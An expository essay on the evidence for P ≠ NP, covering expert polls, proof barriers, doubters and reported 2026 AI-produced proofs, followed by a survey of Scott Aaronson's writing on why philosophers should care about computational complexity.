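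Fox and colleagues conclude that gravity probably obeys quantum mechanics too. They acknowledge that one could reject the principle instead, and that Adrian Kent and others think similar physics suggests gravity might give us more powerful computers. In October 2026 *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* proposed the same test for theories of gravity. Aaronson had noticed a gap in Abrams and Lloyd's earlier nonlinear scheme. A process that magnifies a tiny difference may also magnify tiny errors, so a real device might not work. If that applies to gravity, the theory doesn't violate the principle, and the argument against it fails.

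It is not clear exactly what the principle forbids. Fox and colleagues write that no physical procedure can decide an NP-complete problem in "polynomially many steps". This wording leaves open how precise a step may be and how much energy it may use, even though the judgment about Schönhage's machine depends on precision. Aaronson avoids the word "step". In his version, if you choose a network of 10^8 people, no physical procedure can in general tell you within 10^80 seconds of your own experience, with probability at least 2/3, whether 10^7 of them are all friends with one another.

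Aaronson's version is much clearer, but it is a different claim from P ≠ NP. If P = NP and the best algorithm took n^10000 steps, his version could still be true. If the best algorithm took n^(log log log n) steps, his version would be false even though P ≠ NP. Because his version is about specific input sizes, it needs evidence about those sizes.

Another question is why the principle should concern NP-complete problems rather than, say, factoring. A principle that factoring is infeasible would rule out quantum computers, which Aaronson does not want to do. He replies that, intuitively, a wide gap separates problems with special structure from NP-complete ones. A fast way to tell whether two networks have the same structure would be a mathematical breakthrough, but a fast way to solve NP-complete problems would make us "almost like gods", since we could find a compact theory of any data.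 This would make the principle important, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

The most serious objection is that a mathematician could refute the principle without doing any physics, by finding a practical algorithm for SAT. Aaronson compares the principle to the second law of thermodynamics, which is also about things that merely take too long, but the second law rests on elementary statistics rather than an unproved conjecture. He therefore suggests splitting the principle into mathematical conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, and the physical claim that no physical mechanism makes blind search exponentially faster.

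The physical part of the limit, which applies to knowers who can only test guesses, would survive a proof of P = NP. It also rules out time loops and nonlinear quantum mechanics, because schemes that use them would beat the limit by testing assignments alone. Bennett and colleagues have proved this part within ordinary quantum mechanics, so if quantum mechanics is right, any knower who can only test guesses needs about 2^(n/2) tests, whatever kind of mind or machine it is. For a knower who can also read the formula, the limit is still a conjecture.

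## How strong is the evidence that P ≠ NP?

Nearly every limit on knowledge in these arguments depends on P ≠ NP or on a stronger assumption. Most theorists treat P ≠ NP as true, although nobody has proved it.

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times. Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), gives all the results:

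| Poll | Answers | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 | 88% |

In *Guess Which Way?*, Lipton (2024) takes the rise from 61% to 88% in the share of people choosing P ≠ NP as growing confidence. Much of the rise may come from a change in the poll's format. In 2002, 22 people answered that they didn't know, whereas the 2019 poll used an online form that steered people towards yes or no. Among those who chose a side, the share hardly changed. The strongest figure is that 99% of the people Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP in 2019.

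Gasarch also asked believers in P ≠ NP to imagine hearing from three eminent theorists that somebody has settled the question, but not which way. Of 89 people, 17 said they would then bet on P = NP, and so would Gasarch. That bet is quite reasonable. Suppose you are 95% sure that P ≠ NP, but think the question is 50 times as likely to be settled this year if P = NP as it is if P ≠ NP. The news should then reduce your confidence in P ≠ NP to about 28%.

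### Fifty years of failed searches

Aaronson's *Reasons to believe* (2006) lists ten arguments for P ≠ NP, and the most direct is that people have looked for a fast algorithm for decades without finding one. The search was much wider than it seems, because a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would lead to fast algorithms for all the others. Lipton's *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* (2014) quotes the physicist Aram Harrow, who points out that before 1971 thousands of researchers in unrelated fields were trying to solve 3-SAT quickly without realising it.

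Another argument for P ≠ NP starts from proven results. Every problem in P is in NP, every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some problems in EXP, such as perfect chess on an n × n board, are provably not in P. At least one of the three steps from P to EXP must therefore add problems, and Aaronson asks why all three shouldn't. This makes P = NP look like an odd exception, but doesn't rule it out.

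P = NP would also have many surprising consequences. It would make factoring easy, rule out one-way functions and make NP equal to coNP. A person's probability for P = NP therefore shouldn't exceed their probability for any of these. Yet two of Gasarch's respondents in 2019 thought that P = NP and that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is inconsistent because P = NP would reduce the whole hierarchy to P. Some of these consequences add little to the case against P = NP. About 35% of respondents already thought that factoring was in P, so a fast factoring algorithm would not surprise them much.

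Critics of the argument from failure can point out that theorists have also spent decades failing to prove P ≠ NP. Aaronson replies that the failure to prove P = NP is more informative. That proof needs only one algorithm, and if the algorithm exists, it is hard to explain why nobody has found it. Theorists understand in some detail why their methods can't prove P ≠ NP, which requires ruling out every possible algorithm.

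### Three barriers to a proof

The oldest method for proving that a problem is hard is *diagonalisation*. One constructs a problem whose answer differs from each fast program's on at least one input, by running the program on that input and reversing its answer. This shows that EXP is larger than P. But the argument doesn't depend on how the programs work, so it would still hold if every program could call the same oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay found some oracles with which P = NP and others with which P ≠ NP. An argument that *relativises*, meaning it works with every oracle, therefore can't settle the question either way.

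The proof that IP = PSPACE does look inside, by turning a formula into arithmetic so that Arthur can put other numbers in place of truth values. Aaronson and Wigderson showed in 2008 that this technique is still not enough. They considered programs that can also query a polynomial extending an oracle's answers to numbers other than 0 and 1. Results like IP = PSPACE still hold in this setting, but an argument that still works there can't settle P versus NP. They called this barrier *algebrisation*.

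In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if some problems are hard enough to support strong cryptography, a wide class of arguments for P ≠ NP must fail. This obstacle is called the *natural proofs* barrier. One way to prove that SAT needs large circuits is to find a property that SAT has and no function with a small circuit has. In the proofs that theorists had found for weaker circuits, the property was common among random functions, and a computer could quickly test for it given a table of all the function's values. (For a function of 20 bits, the table has about a million entries.) Such a test would distinguish random functions from every function with a small circuit. But cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute *pseudorandom functions*, which look random to anyone without the secret key. If some of these functions are strong enough to resist a test that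 reads the whole table, no property of this kind exists.

*A Panel on P vs NP* (Lipton, 2017) gives an example of how such a proof defeats itself. The *discrete logarithm* problem is to find x from the remainder when g^x is divided by a prime. For example, if 3^x leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, x can be 3. A natural proof that only very large circuits can solve this problem would provide a way to solve it with smaller ones.

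A reader's comment on *Scott and P versus NP* (2006) uses the natural proofs barrier as evidence that P ≠ NP. Theorists have been unable to prove lower bounds even for some rather weak kinds of circuit. The barrier helps explain this failure if strong pseudorandom functions exist. If P = NP, no such functions exist, and the failure needs another explanation. The argument has some force, but a lack of ideas would explain the failure equally well whether or not P = NP.

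Lipton (2020), in *Our Thoughts on P=NP*, suspects a simple obstacle to proving that P ≠ NP. An algorithm that has to compute a string x could compute a random string y in one place and the sum of x and y in another, then combine them at the end. Neither part looks like progress towards x, so a proof can't show that x is hard to compute by measuring how close the algorithm has come at each step. Lipton thinks this difficulty might be a hint that people are wrong to guess that P ≠ NP.

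### Could the axioms leave it open?

P versus NP may remain unsolved because neither answer follows from the usual axioms of mathematics. Four of the 100 respondents to Gasarch's 2002 poll thought so, and Aaronson examined the possibility in "Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?" (2003).

Even if P versus NP were independent of the axioms, it would still have an answer. Aaronson says in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that either some machine decides SAT in polynomial time or none does, whatever axioms a proof might need. But people might have no way to find out which. If the Riemann hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can show it, so a proof that the axioms don't settle the hypothesis would also prove it true. Lipton's co-author Ken Regan notes that P ≠ NP is different. Checking finitely many formulas can't show that a program solves every formula in polynomial time, and checking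 finitely many programs can't show that every program fails. If P = NP were true but unprovable, someone could even have a polynomial-time program for SAT with no way to prove that it was one.

Nobody has much evidence that the question is independent. Lipton notes that the known combinatorial statements that ordinary arithmetic can't prove involve functions that grow extraordinarily fast, and he sees no place for such a function in P versus NP. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi proved a related result in the early 1990s. If someone used the known methods to prove that strong systems of arithmetic can't prove P ≠ NP, SAT would have an algorithm that runs in barely more than polynomial time, so such a proof would come very close to proving P = NP.

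### The electric fence

In 2014 Aaronson replaced the list of ten arguments with a better one. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, he puts the probability that P ≠ NP closer to 99% than to 50%, because the conjecture has passed severe tests that it would have had no good reason to pass if it were false.

Suppose a city with n districts wants to build as few fire stations as possible while giving every district a station nearby. This problem, called *set cover*, is NP-hard. An obvious shortcut is to keep building whichever station would serve the most unserved districts. In 1979 Václav Chvátal showed that this never uses more than about ln n times the smallest possible number of stations, which for 1,000 districts is about seven times. Decades later, other theorists used different methods to prove that guaranteeing at most 0.99 × ln n times the smallest number, or any smaller fraction of ln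 n, is NP-hard. If the shortcut's guarantee had been 2% better, or the hardness result 2% stronger, the two results together would have proved P = NP.

Aaronson knows of many such near misses, in which the algorithms and the hardness proofs approach the same threshold from opposite sides and never cross. P ≠ NP would explain this, because crossing would then be a contradiction, whereas if P = NP, nothing prevents them from crossing and every near miss is a coincidence. He knows of no near misses in the other direction, where a small change in some number would have given a proof of P ≠ NP.

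Regan finds the detail of the border between easy and hard problems equally telling. For example, counting the solutions of certain quadratic equations is easy if the variables range over 0, 1, 2 and 3, but hard if they range over only 0 and 1. Regan asks why mathematicians would see such an intricate border if P = NP and counting were also easy.

One answer is that the fence might separate known methods from unknown ones. Regan suggested that SAT might have an n^20-step algorithm that works in some unfamiliar way. Known algorithms would then still stop exactly where the hardness results begin. Aaronson thought it unlikely that P would be "severed into two" like this. Lipton and Regan replied that something similar had happened before. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method opened the way to solving a large family of optimisation problems in polynomial time, and many later algorithms,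 including Goemans and Williamson's, depend on solving them. Before Khachiyan, a theorist might have put these problems on the hard side of the fence.

A reader pointed out that the comparison is not quite fair, because a fence like Aaronson's would have separated those problems from the NP-complete ones, and most theorists still put it there. But the suggestion shows that the near misses are evidence about all algorithms only if the known ones are a fair sample. Harrow notes that most known algorithms exploit just a couple of kinds of structure. This may be because people have found nearly all the important methods, or because researchers with similar mathematical training keep having the same ideas.

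### The doubters

Donald Knuth, a founder of the analysis of algorithms, is the best-known believer in P = NP. In InformIT's *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth* (2014), he says that, for some fixed number M, an algorithm probably exists that solves every NP problem of size n in n^M steps. If M is unimaginably large, so many algorithms run within n^M steps that Knuth finds it hard to believe they all fail.

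The number of possible n^M-step algorithms is weak evidence that one of them solves SAT, because there are just as many for chess on an n × n board, and all of them provably fail. Knuth's better reason for suspecting that P = NP is that proofs like Robertson and Seymour's show that fast algorithms exist without revealing them. Because of such proofs, the failure to find a fast algorithm for SAT is weaker evidence that P ≠ NP, but they don't show that SAT has one. Knuth doubts that anyone will ever know M. *Knuth on P v NP, god(s)* quotes a profile in which Knuth says that P probably equals NP, "but we will never know why".

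Richard Lipton is undecided about whether P = NP, partly because mathematicians have guessed wrong before. Gauss noticed that the logarithmic integral, a formula for estimating how many primes there are up to a given number, was slightly too high for every number anyone had checked. For more than a century people widely believed that it was always too high, until John Littlewood proved that it is too low infinitely often, though the first such case may be immensely large. Lipton concedes that people often guess right too, as they did with the four-colour theorem.

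Lipton also argues that most people who looked for SAT algorithms wanted practical ones. An algorithm that takes n^20 steps was no more useful to them than one that takes 2^n, so they had little reason to look for it, and their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

### What autumn 2026 did to the evidence

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports Lipton. The new 3-SAT algorithms are useless on any formula a computer could store, so a search for practical methods would not have led to them. They also undermine part of Aaronson's case, because the 2014 essay had applied the fence argument to running times as well as to approximation. One of its examples used *free games*, puzzles for two cooperating players. Aaronson and colleagues had found an algorithm that approximately solves a free game of size N in about N^(log N) steps, and a translation that turns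 a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a free game of size about 2^√n. Together they solve 3-SAT in about 2^(√n × √n) = 2^n steps, which is no better than exhaustive search, but a slightly better algorithm or translation would have been faster than exhaustive search.

Aaronson thought that such coincidences strongly suggested that 3-SAT needs exponential time, because otherwise they would be unexplained "spooky action at a distance". 3-SAT turned out not to need exponential time, so that explanation was wrong. A weaker explanation still fits. The improved free-game algorithm that Aaronson imagined would have solved 3-SAT in about 2^(√n log n) steps, far fewer than the new algorithms take, and the older Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules that out. The limit on fast algorithms may therefore be real but in a slightly different place, and near misses can't locate it precisely. P ≠ NP needs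 much less precision, since it requires only that SAT takes more than polynomial time.

Experts made the opposite mistake about multiplying tables of numbers, where they expected a faster method than is possible. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n × n tables, and any method needs at least n² because it has to read the entries. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen showed that the exponent could be lower than 3, and over the decades Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it would turn out to be 2. OpenAI's proofs show that it is 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is a billion steps rather than a hundred million. Aaronson was sceptical of his colleagues' confidence because he had seen no strong argument for 2, but he had never expected that proving the exponent is above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

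Theorists thought 3-SAT was harder than it is because they took a long run without progress as a sign of a limit. Many also thought that multiplying tables of numbers was easier than it is, because they expected progress to continue to the lowest conceivable exponent. These errors suggest that experts' confidence went beyond their evidence, but not that experts consistently overestimate hardness.

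A third case went as expected. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, called VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two ways of combining the entries of an n × n table. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Larger tables involve many more products, about 2.4 × 10^18 when n is 20. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. Subtraction allows enough cancellation for a computer to find a 20 × 20 determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known method takes about 2^n steps.

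VP ≠ VNP is the claim that circuits that only add and multiply cannot compute the permanent with a polynomial number of operations. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof by a Claude model, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later, both with Lean certificates. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's version shows that the circuits need at least about n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)) operations for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but its exponent grows slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm natural, the exponent would reach 10 only when n had 435 digits.

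Aaronson reports that both proofs that VP ≠ VNP end in a diagonalisation, which should allow them to avoid the natural proofs barrier. They do not use geometric complexity theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed partly to settle VP versus VNP, and which several of Gasarch's respondents had seemed to favour for P versus NP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) cites a *New Scientist* article in which Tom Gur of Cambridge said that the result goes far beyond earlier techniques, but that its range of application needs more study. Varun Kanade of Oxford said in the same article that P versus NP still requires new methods.

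VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, but in 2000 Peter Bürgisser proved a result in the other direction. If VP and VNP were equal when the numbers are remainders after division by a prime, then every problem in NP would have circuits of polynomial size. Most theorists believe that NP-complete problems have no such circuits, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. That belief therefore predicted VP ≠ VNP, and the prediction could have failed.

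### From 97% to 95% to 96%

Aaronson was 97% confident that P ≠ NP before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 95% after it, and 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. In odds, these are about 32 to 1, 19 to 1 and 24 to 1. He therefore treated the refutation as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP, and VP ≠ VNP as about 1.3 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP.

The drop looks small for anyone who had strongly believed the hypothesis. P = NP implies that the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone gave P ≠ NP a probability of 97% and thought the hypothesis was 90% likely to be true if P ≠ NP. This person gave 9.7% to the possibility that P ≠ NP and the hypothesis is false, and 3% to P = NP. Once the hypothesis is known to be false, only these two possibilities remain, so the probability of P ≠ NP should fall to 9.7/12.7, or about 76%. A drop to 95% would be right for someone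 who had thought the hypothesis only about 41% likely if P ≠ NP.

Aaronson can defend the smaller drop because the news was more specific than "the hypothesis is false". Two companies' models found algorithms only barely faster than exponential. That is a natural discovery if P ≠ NP, but if P = NP, such a successful search might have found something much faster. Nobody can calculate how much this should matter, so the gap between 76% and 95% is a fair measure of how much room the evidence leaves for disagreement.

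In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved that *Landau–Siegel zeros*, certain hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of functions used to study primes, don't exist. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that the proof was eight pages long and that Ben Green of Oxford reduced it to five. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman said that proofs like this strongly suggest P ≠ NP, since they are so much easier to check than to find. But one hard search doesn't show that no fast general method exists. The case also shows that specialists can miss a five-page argument for decades, which makes their failure to find a fast algorithm weaker evidence for P ≠ NP.

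### Where the question stands

In June 2026, according to 凤凰网, Fortnow saw no viable line of attack on P versus NP. Fortnow advised people to try something much easier, proving that SAT has no algorithm that takes n² steps, and predicted they would fail at that too. By 25 November, Aaronson felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt that began on 22 November, in which Lean must verify every claim the AI agents make. After about twenty hours the agents had proved 457 small results, and Maier saw no sign that an answer was any closer. Basu and Sabin on 28 November and Fortnow on 3 December still described the question as unsettled.

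Aaronson is also virtually certain that AI companies are holding back major results in cryptography, though he is much less sure what they are. Even a fast way to factor large numbers would be only weak evidence for P = NP, since factoring is probably not NP-complete. Of the people in Gasarch's 2019 poll who believed P ≠ NP, 28 out of 98 already thought factoring was easy.

Failure to prove P ≠ NP could matter more in future than it has so far. Aaronson discounted that failure because theorists could hardly prove lower bounds of any kind, and in November 2026 AI systems proved several that experts had thought far out of reach. The three barriers still apply to P ≠ NP, so a few more months without a proof would mean little. But if these systems answer most of the neighbouring questions and still cannot prove P ≠ NP, the lack of a proof will start to count as evidence that P = NP, or that the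 axioms cannot settle the question.

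## What have Aaronson's essays contributed to philosophy?

Scott Aaronson has written about the philosophical side of P versus NP for more than twenty years. His early papers, including a 2003 paper on whether the standard axioms can settle the question and a 2005 paper on soap films and other proposed physical shortcuts to solving hard problems, appeared in periodicals for theoretical computer scientists. "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011) addressed philosophers directly. Aaronson wrote its 53 pages in about two months and described it as "basically a huge, sprawling mess". MIT Press published it in 2013 in a volume on Turing, Gödel and computability.

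Philosophers contributed to the essay from the start. Aaronson credits Agustín Rayo with suggesting the section on logical omniscience, Oron Shagrir with the discussion of grue, and Alex Byrne with a section on whether a waterfall can compute. Rayo later developed the theory of fragmented minds with Adam Elga.

The 2011 essay also connected knowledge to the main proposal of Aaronson's 2005 paper, that no physical process can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The essay compares this proposal with a story about time travel. You learn Shakespeare's plays from a book, then go back in time and dictate them to Shakespeare, who publishes the plays that later appear in your book. The story contains no contradiction, but nobody in it ever does the work of writing *Hamlet*. David Deutsch concluded that it violates a principle that knowledge needs a causal process to bring it into existence. Aaronson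 presents the 2005 proposal as a version of Deutsch's principle for complexity theory. If a time loop produced a satisfying assignment for a hard formula, the assignment would be correct, but, as with *Hamlet* in the story, nobody would have done the work of finding it.

The essay asked, but left open, how people form intuitions about unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Aaronson answered in 2014 with his argument about the electric fence. His 2017 survey is mostly about mathematics, but it qualifies the essay's analogy between P = NP and composing symphonies.

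### Two rules and a recurring pattern

Aaronson set two conditions for including a topic in the 2011 essay. It had to involve a philosophical problem, such as the justification of induction, and not just a technical problem in logic. The argument also had to use specific insights from complexity theory, not just the idea of complexity or the fact that hard problems exist.

The essay does not always meet the second condition. Aaronson points out that a lookup table could pass Turing's test, but only if it were impossibly large. Showing this requires only counting the possible conversations, and Aaronson acknowledges that Ned Block, Stuart Shieber and others had already made versions of the point. Shieber later strengthened it using physics. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post about that work, reports that the limits on how much information space-time can store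 and transmit would prevent a memorizing machine from passing a test longer than a few seconds.

After readers commented on the first version of the essay, Aaronson added what he called a note of humility. He writes that complexity theory contributes useful perspectives on the problems he discusses but "dissolves" none of them. He warns that some puzzles survive the analysis and that the analysis introduces new ones.

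In most of his arguments, Aaronson takes a question whose answer seems trivial once we know that a task is computable, asks how long the computation takes, and finds a difference between cases that had looked alike.

| Question | If only computability counts | If time counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Could machines replace mathematicians? | A machine can find any proof of limited length | It depends on how fast the search time grows with the length |
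| Which primes do people know? | Anyone can define a prime larger than the record and a program that finds it | People know those whose digits a provably fast method produces |
| What does a learner need? | Enough examples, because the learner can test every rule | Enough examples and a fast way to find a rule that fits |
| What does natural selection explain? | Very little, because blind chance would eventually produce any organism | How complex organisms arose within a few billion years |

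Only the questions about mathematicians and learners depend on P versus NP or a related conjecture. Whether a prime counts as known depends on the methods people have, and the point about natural selection depends on the age of the Earth.

Aaronson's use of complexity theory has worked best on known primes, because it explains why mathematicians count the largest prime on record as known but not "the first prime after it". It does not address Hume's problem of induction, because Valiant's model of learning assumes that future cases will resemble past ones.

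Aaronson holds that, in general, complexity theory helps when we want to know whether a fact explains anything. It tends not to help when we ask only whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of inference between them. For example, a Turing machine either stops or runs forever, and Aaronson holds that if it stops after 2^(2^10000) steps, its output is as definite as if it had stopped after ten.

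### A waterfall that plays chess

Byrne's suggestion led to one of the essay's clearest uses of the pattern. John Searle and Hilary Putnam argued that physical objects compute things only under an interpretation, and that nearly any complicated object can be interpreted as computing anything. The water in a waterfall, for example, passes through a huge number of states, and someone could match these to the steps of a chess program and claim that the waterfall is playing chess. If such a match is enough for computing, it means little to say that a brain computes.

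David Chalmers replied that a real chess computer must also be able to respond correctly to moves its opponent could have made but didn't. Aaronson cites this reply and also asks how much computation the translation takes. To get chess moves from a waterfall, we need one program that translates a position into a starting state of the water, and another that translates the resulting state into a move. If these programs could produce the moves just as fast without the waterfall, then the waterfall contributes nothing to the computation. With an ordinary chess computer, the translation consists of typing in the position and reading the screen, which is far easier than choosing a good move.

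Complexity theorists impose the same requirement on reductions. A translation from map colouring to SAT is informative because it takes much less work than colouring the map seems to. If the translator first solved the colouring problem and then wrote down a satisfiable or unsatisfiable formula to match, the translation would be correct, but we would learn nothing from it about how the two problems are related.

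A defender of Putnam could object that this shows only that waterfalls are useless for playing chess, not that they aren't computing. For a single finished game, someone could still pair the states of the water with the moves. But they would need to know the moves already, just as someone who writes a program that prints "43 and 37" needs to know the factors of 1591. The objection does show that Aaronson's test measures what an object contributes to answering a family of questions. Someone who thinks that computing consists of going through one sequence of states, regardless of what would have happened under other conditions, has no reason to accept the test. The test does not depend on P ≠ NP, because it only compares the work needed to answer the questions with and without the waterfall.

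### Games and equilibria

Economic theory often assumes that people choose rationally, no matter how much calculation this takes. The essay tests that assumption on the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

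Suppose two people play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both know how many rounds there are. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so both will. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perfectly rational players therefore end with 100 points each, when they could have had 300. In experiments, people do not behave this way.

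In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that a limit on memory can restore cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds. If each player is a simple machine with at least two internal states but fewer states than rounds, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Roughly, this is because a player has to count the rounds to plan a defection in the last one.

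Aaronson concedes that many such limits have little to do with complexity theory. A result from 2006 fits the essay's second rule better. John Nash had proved that every game of this general kind has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, with improvements by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, showed that finding one is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for the same reason that equilibria must. The answer to the yes-or-no question "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes, so the problem cannot be NP-complete in the usual sense. P = NP would make equilibria easy to find, but no one has proved that they are hard to find if P ≠ NP.

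Critics can ask how often this hardness shows up in real markets. Aaronson answers that one can ask the same about the theorem that equilibria exist. If that theorem matters in debates about free markets and government intervention, so does the theorem that equilibria are hard to find. This seems fair, but it supports using both theorems or neither, and an economist who doubts that real markets reach equilibria could choose neither.

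### Four criticisms of the field

Near the end of the essay, Aaronson lists four common criticisms of complexity theory:

1. It makes only asymptotic claims, which need not imply anything about problems of the sizes people care about, and which no finite amount of data can confirm or refute.
2. Many of its basic principles, such as P ≠ NP, are unproved.
3. It studies only one type of computer, the serial and deterministic Turing machine, and ignores the messier computation found in nature.
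4. It studies only worst cases, which may be untypical of the problems that arise in practice.

Aaronson replies to the complaint that complexity theory studies only Turing machines and worst cases, which he says has become much less accurate since the 1980s. Theorists now also study quantum computers, parallel machines and evolution. They have also studied average-case hardness extensively, and have proved that a few problems, such as discrete logarithms, are as hard on random inputs as on the hardest ones. Nobody has proved this for any NP-complete problem. Aaronson thinks that switching to average cases would complicate his essay's arguments without changing the conclusions much, but he grants that it would require specifying which distribution people's questions come from.

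He offers no such rebuttal to the complaints about asymptotic claims and unproved principles, which he leaves to philosophers as open questions. He asks what it means for a finite number of observations to support an asymptotic claim, and whether easier statements that theorists can prove could support the same philosophical conclusions as P ≠ NP. In one case the answer seems to be yes, since it is proven that no agent limited to polynomial time can play perfect chess on an n × n board, whether or not P = NP.

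Aaronson's general defence is that every science uses imperfect theories, and that anyone who rejects the conclusions of the best one available should explain why. For example, someone who believes that quantum computers will never be faster than ordinary ones at anything useful might hold that quantum mechanics is wrong or incomplete, that ordinary computers have fast algorithms nobody has found, or that the overheads of building a quantum computer cancel its advantage. Complexity theory does not settle which is true, but it makes the sceptic either choose a claim that an experiment or a proof could refute, or explain why one of them must hold.

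### Readers and successors

In 2011 Aaronson found it surprising that complexity theory had influenced philosophy so much less than computability theory had. He considered several explanations, including the difficulty of the mathematics, but partly blamed complexity theorists for failing to explain what they could offer.

Aaronson had not known much of the earlier philosophical work. When he announced the essay on his blog, a reader pointed him to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, and he went through the 32 entries it listed on computational complexity. Most proved theorems about how hard various logics are, and some used the phrase "computational complexity" in another sense or cited no result from the field. He then added references to Cherniak and Morton, whose articles he calls perhaps the closest in spirit to the essay.

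By April 2025 PhilArchive's *computational complexity* category, on PhilPapers' sister site, held 163 entries, about five times as many. That count overstates the growth of serious work, because the category has no editor and seven of the first ten entries are manuscripts by one author, most of them about treating moments of time as fuzzy. A reader of the blog had asked Aaronson whether it was wise to encourage philosophers to look at the field. He replied that anyone who builds a bridge between disciplines risks having someone "drive a truckload of foolishness over it", but the benefits usually outweigh the risks.

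Much of the early discussion of the essay took place online. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, shared Aaronson's abstract, and the announcement on his own blog drew 160 comments. In *Scott Aaronson on why philosophers should care about computational complexity*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader preferred the waterfall section to the treatment in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. Aaronson had hoped for more, writing that complexity theory would have made it as a field when philosophers argued about it as much as they argue about physics or neuroscience.

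Walter Dean's entry on complexity theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends Aaronson's essay as a philosophically oriented survey. The entry's section on logical omniscience discusses Cherniak, Morton, and Artemov and Kuznets, but not Aaronson's proposal. Dean's article *Computational complexity theory and the philosophy of mathematics* (2019) adds new questions, such as why P versus NP has been so hard to resolve, to the traditional ones.

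Other philosophers apply the field's ideas to problems that the essay did not treat at length. In a 2023 article, Andrew Arana and Will Stafford argue that an account of mathematical understanding should explain why some proofs are harder to discover than others. They note that logicians have paid much more attention to the length of proofs, which measures how hard they are to check. In 2024, Jakob Stenseke asked why moral philosophers should care about computational complexity and examined which kinds of moral machines are possible given what computers can feasibly do.

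Some of this work questions the polynomial-time standard on which many of Aaronson's arguments rely. In *Universality, Invariance, and the Foundations of Computational Complexity*, Cuffaro argues that complexity theory is a practical science. On this view, the standard is a very successful guide to which problems are feasible, not a metaphysical boundary between good and bad algorithms. Aaronson commented on a draft of the chapter and could accept most of it, since he also defends the standard because it has worked well in practice.

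Pantsar (2020), in *Descriptive Complexity, Computational Tractability, and the Logical and Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics*, raises a similar problem for theories of the mind. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that only problems in P can model human abilities. Pantsar objects to applying complexity classes so directly to people, and recommends studying the algorithms they could use on inputs of the sizes they encounter.
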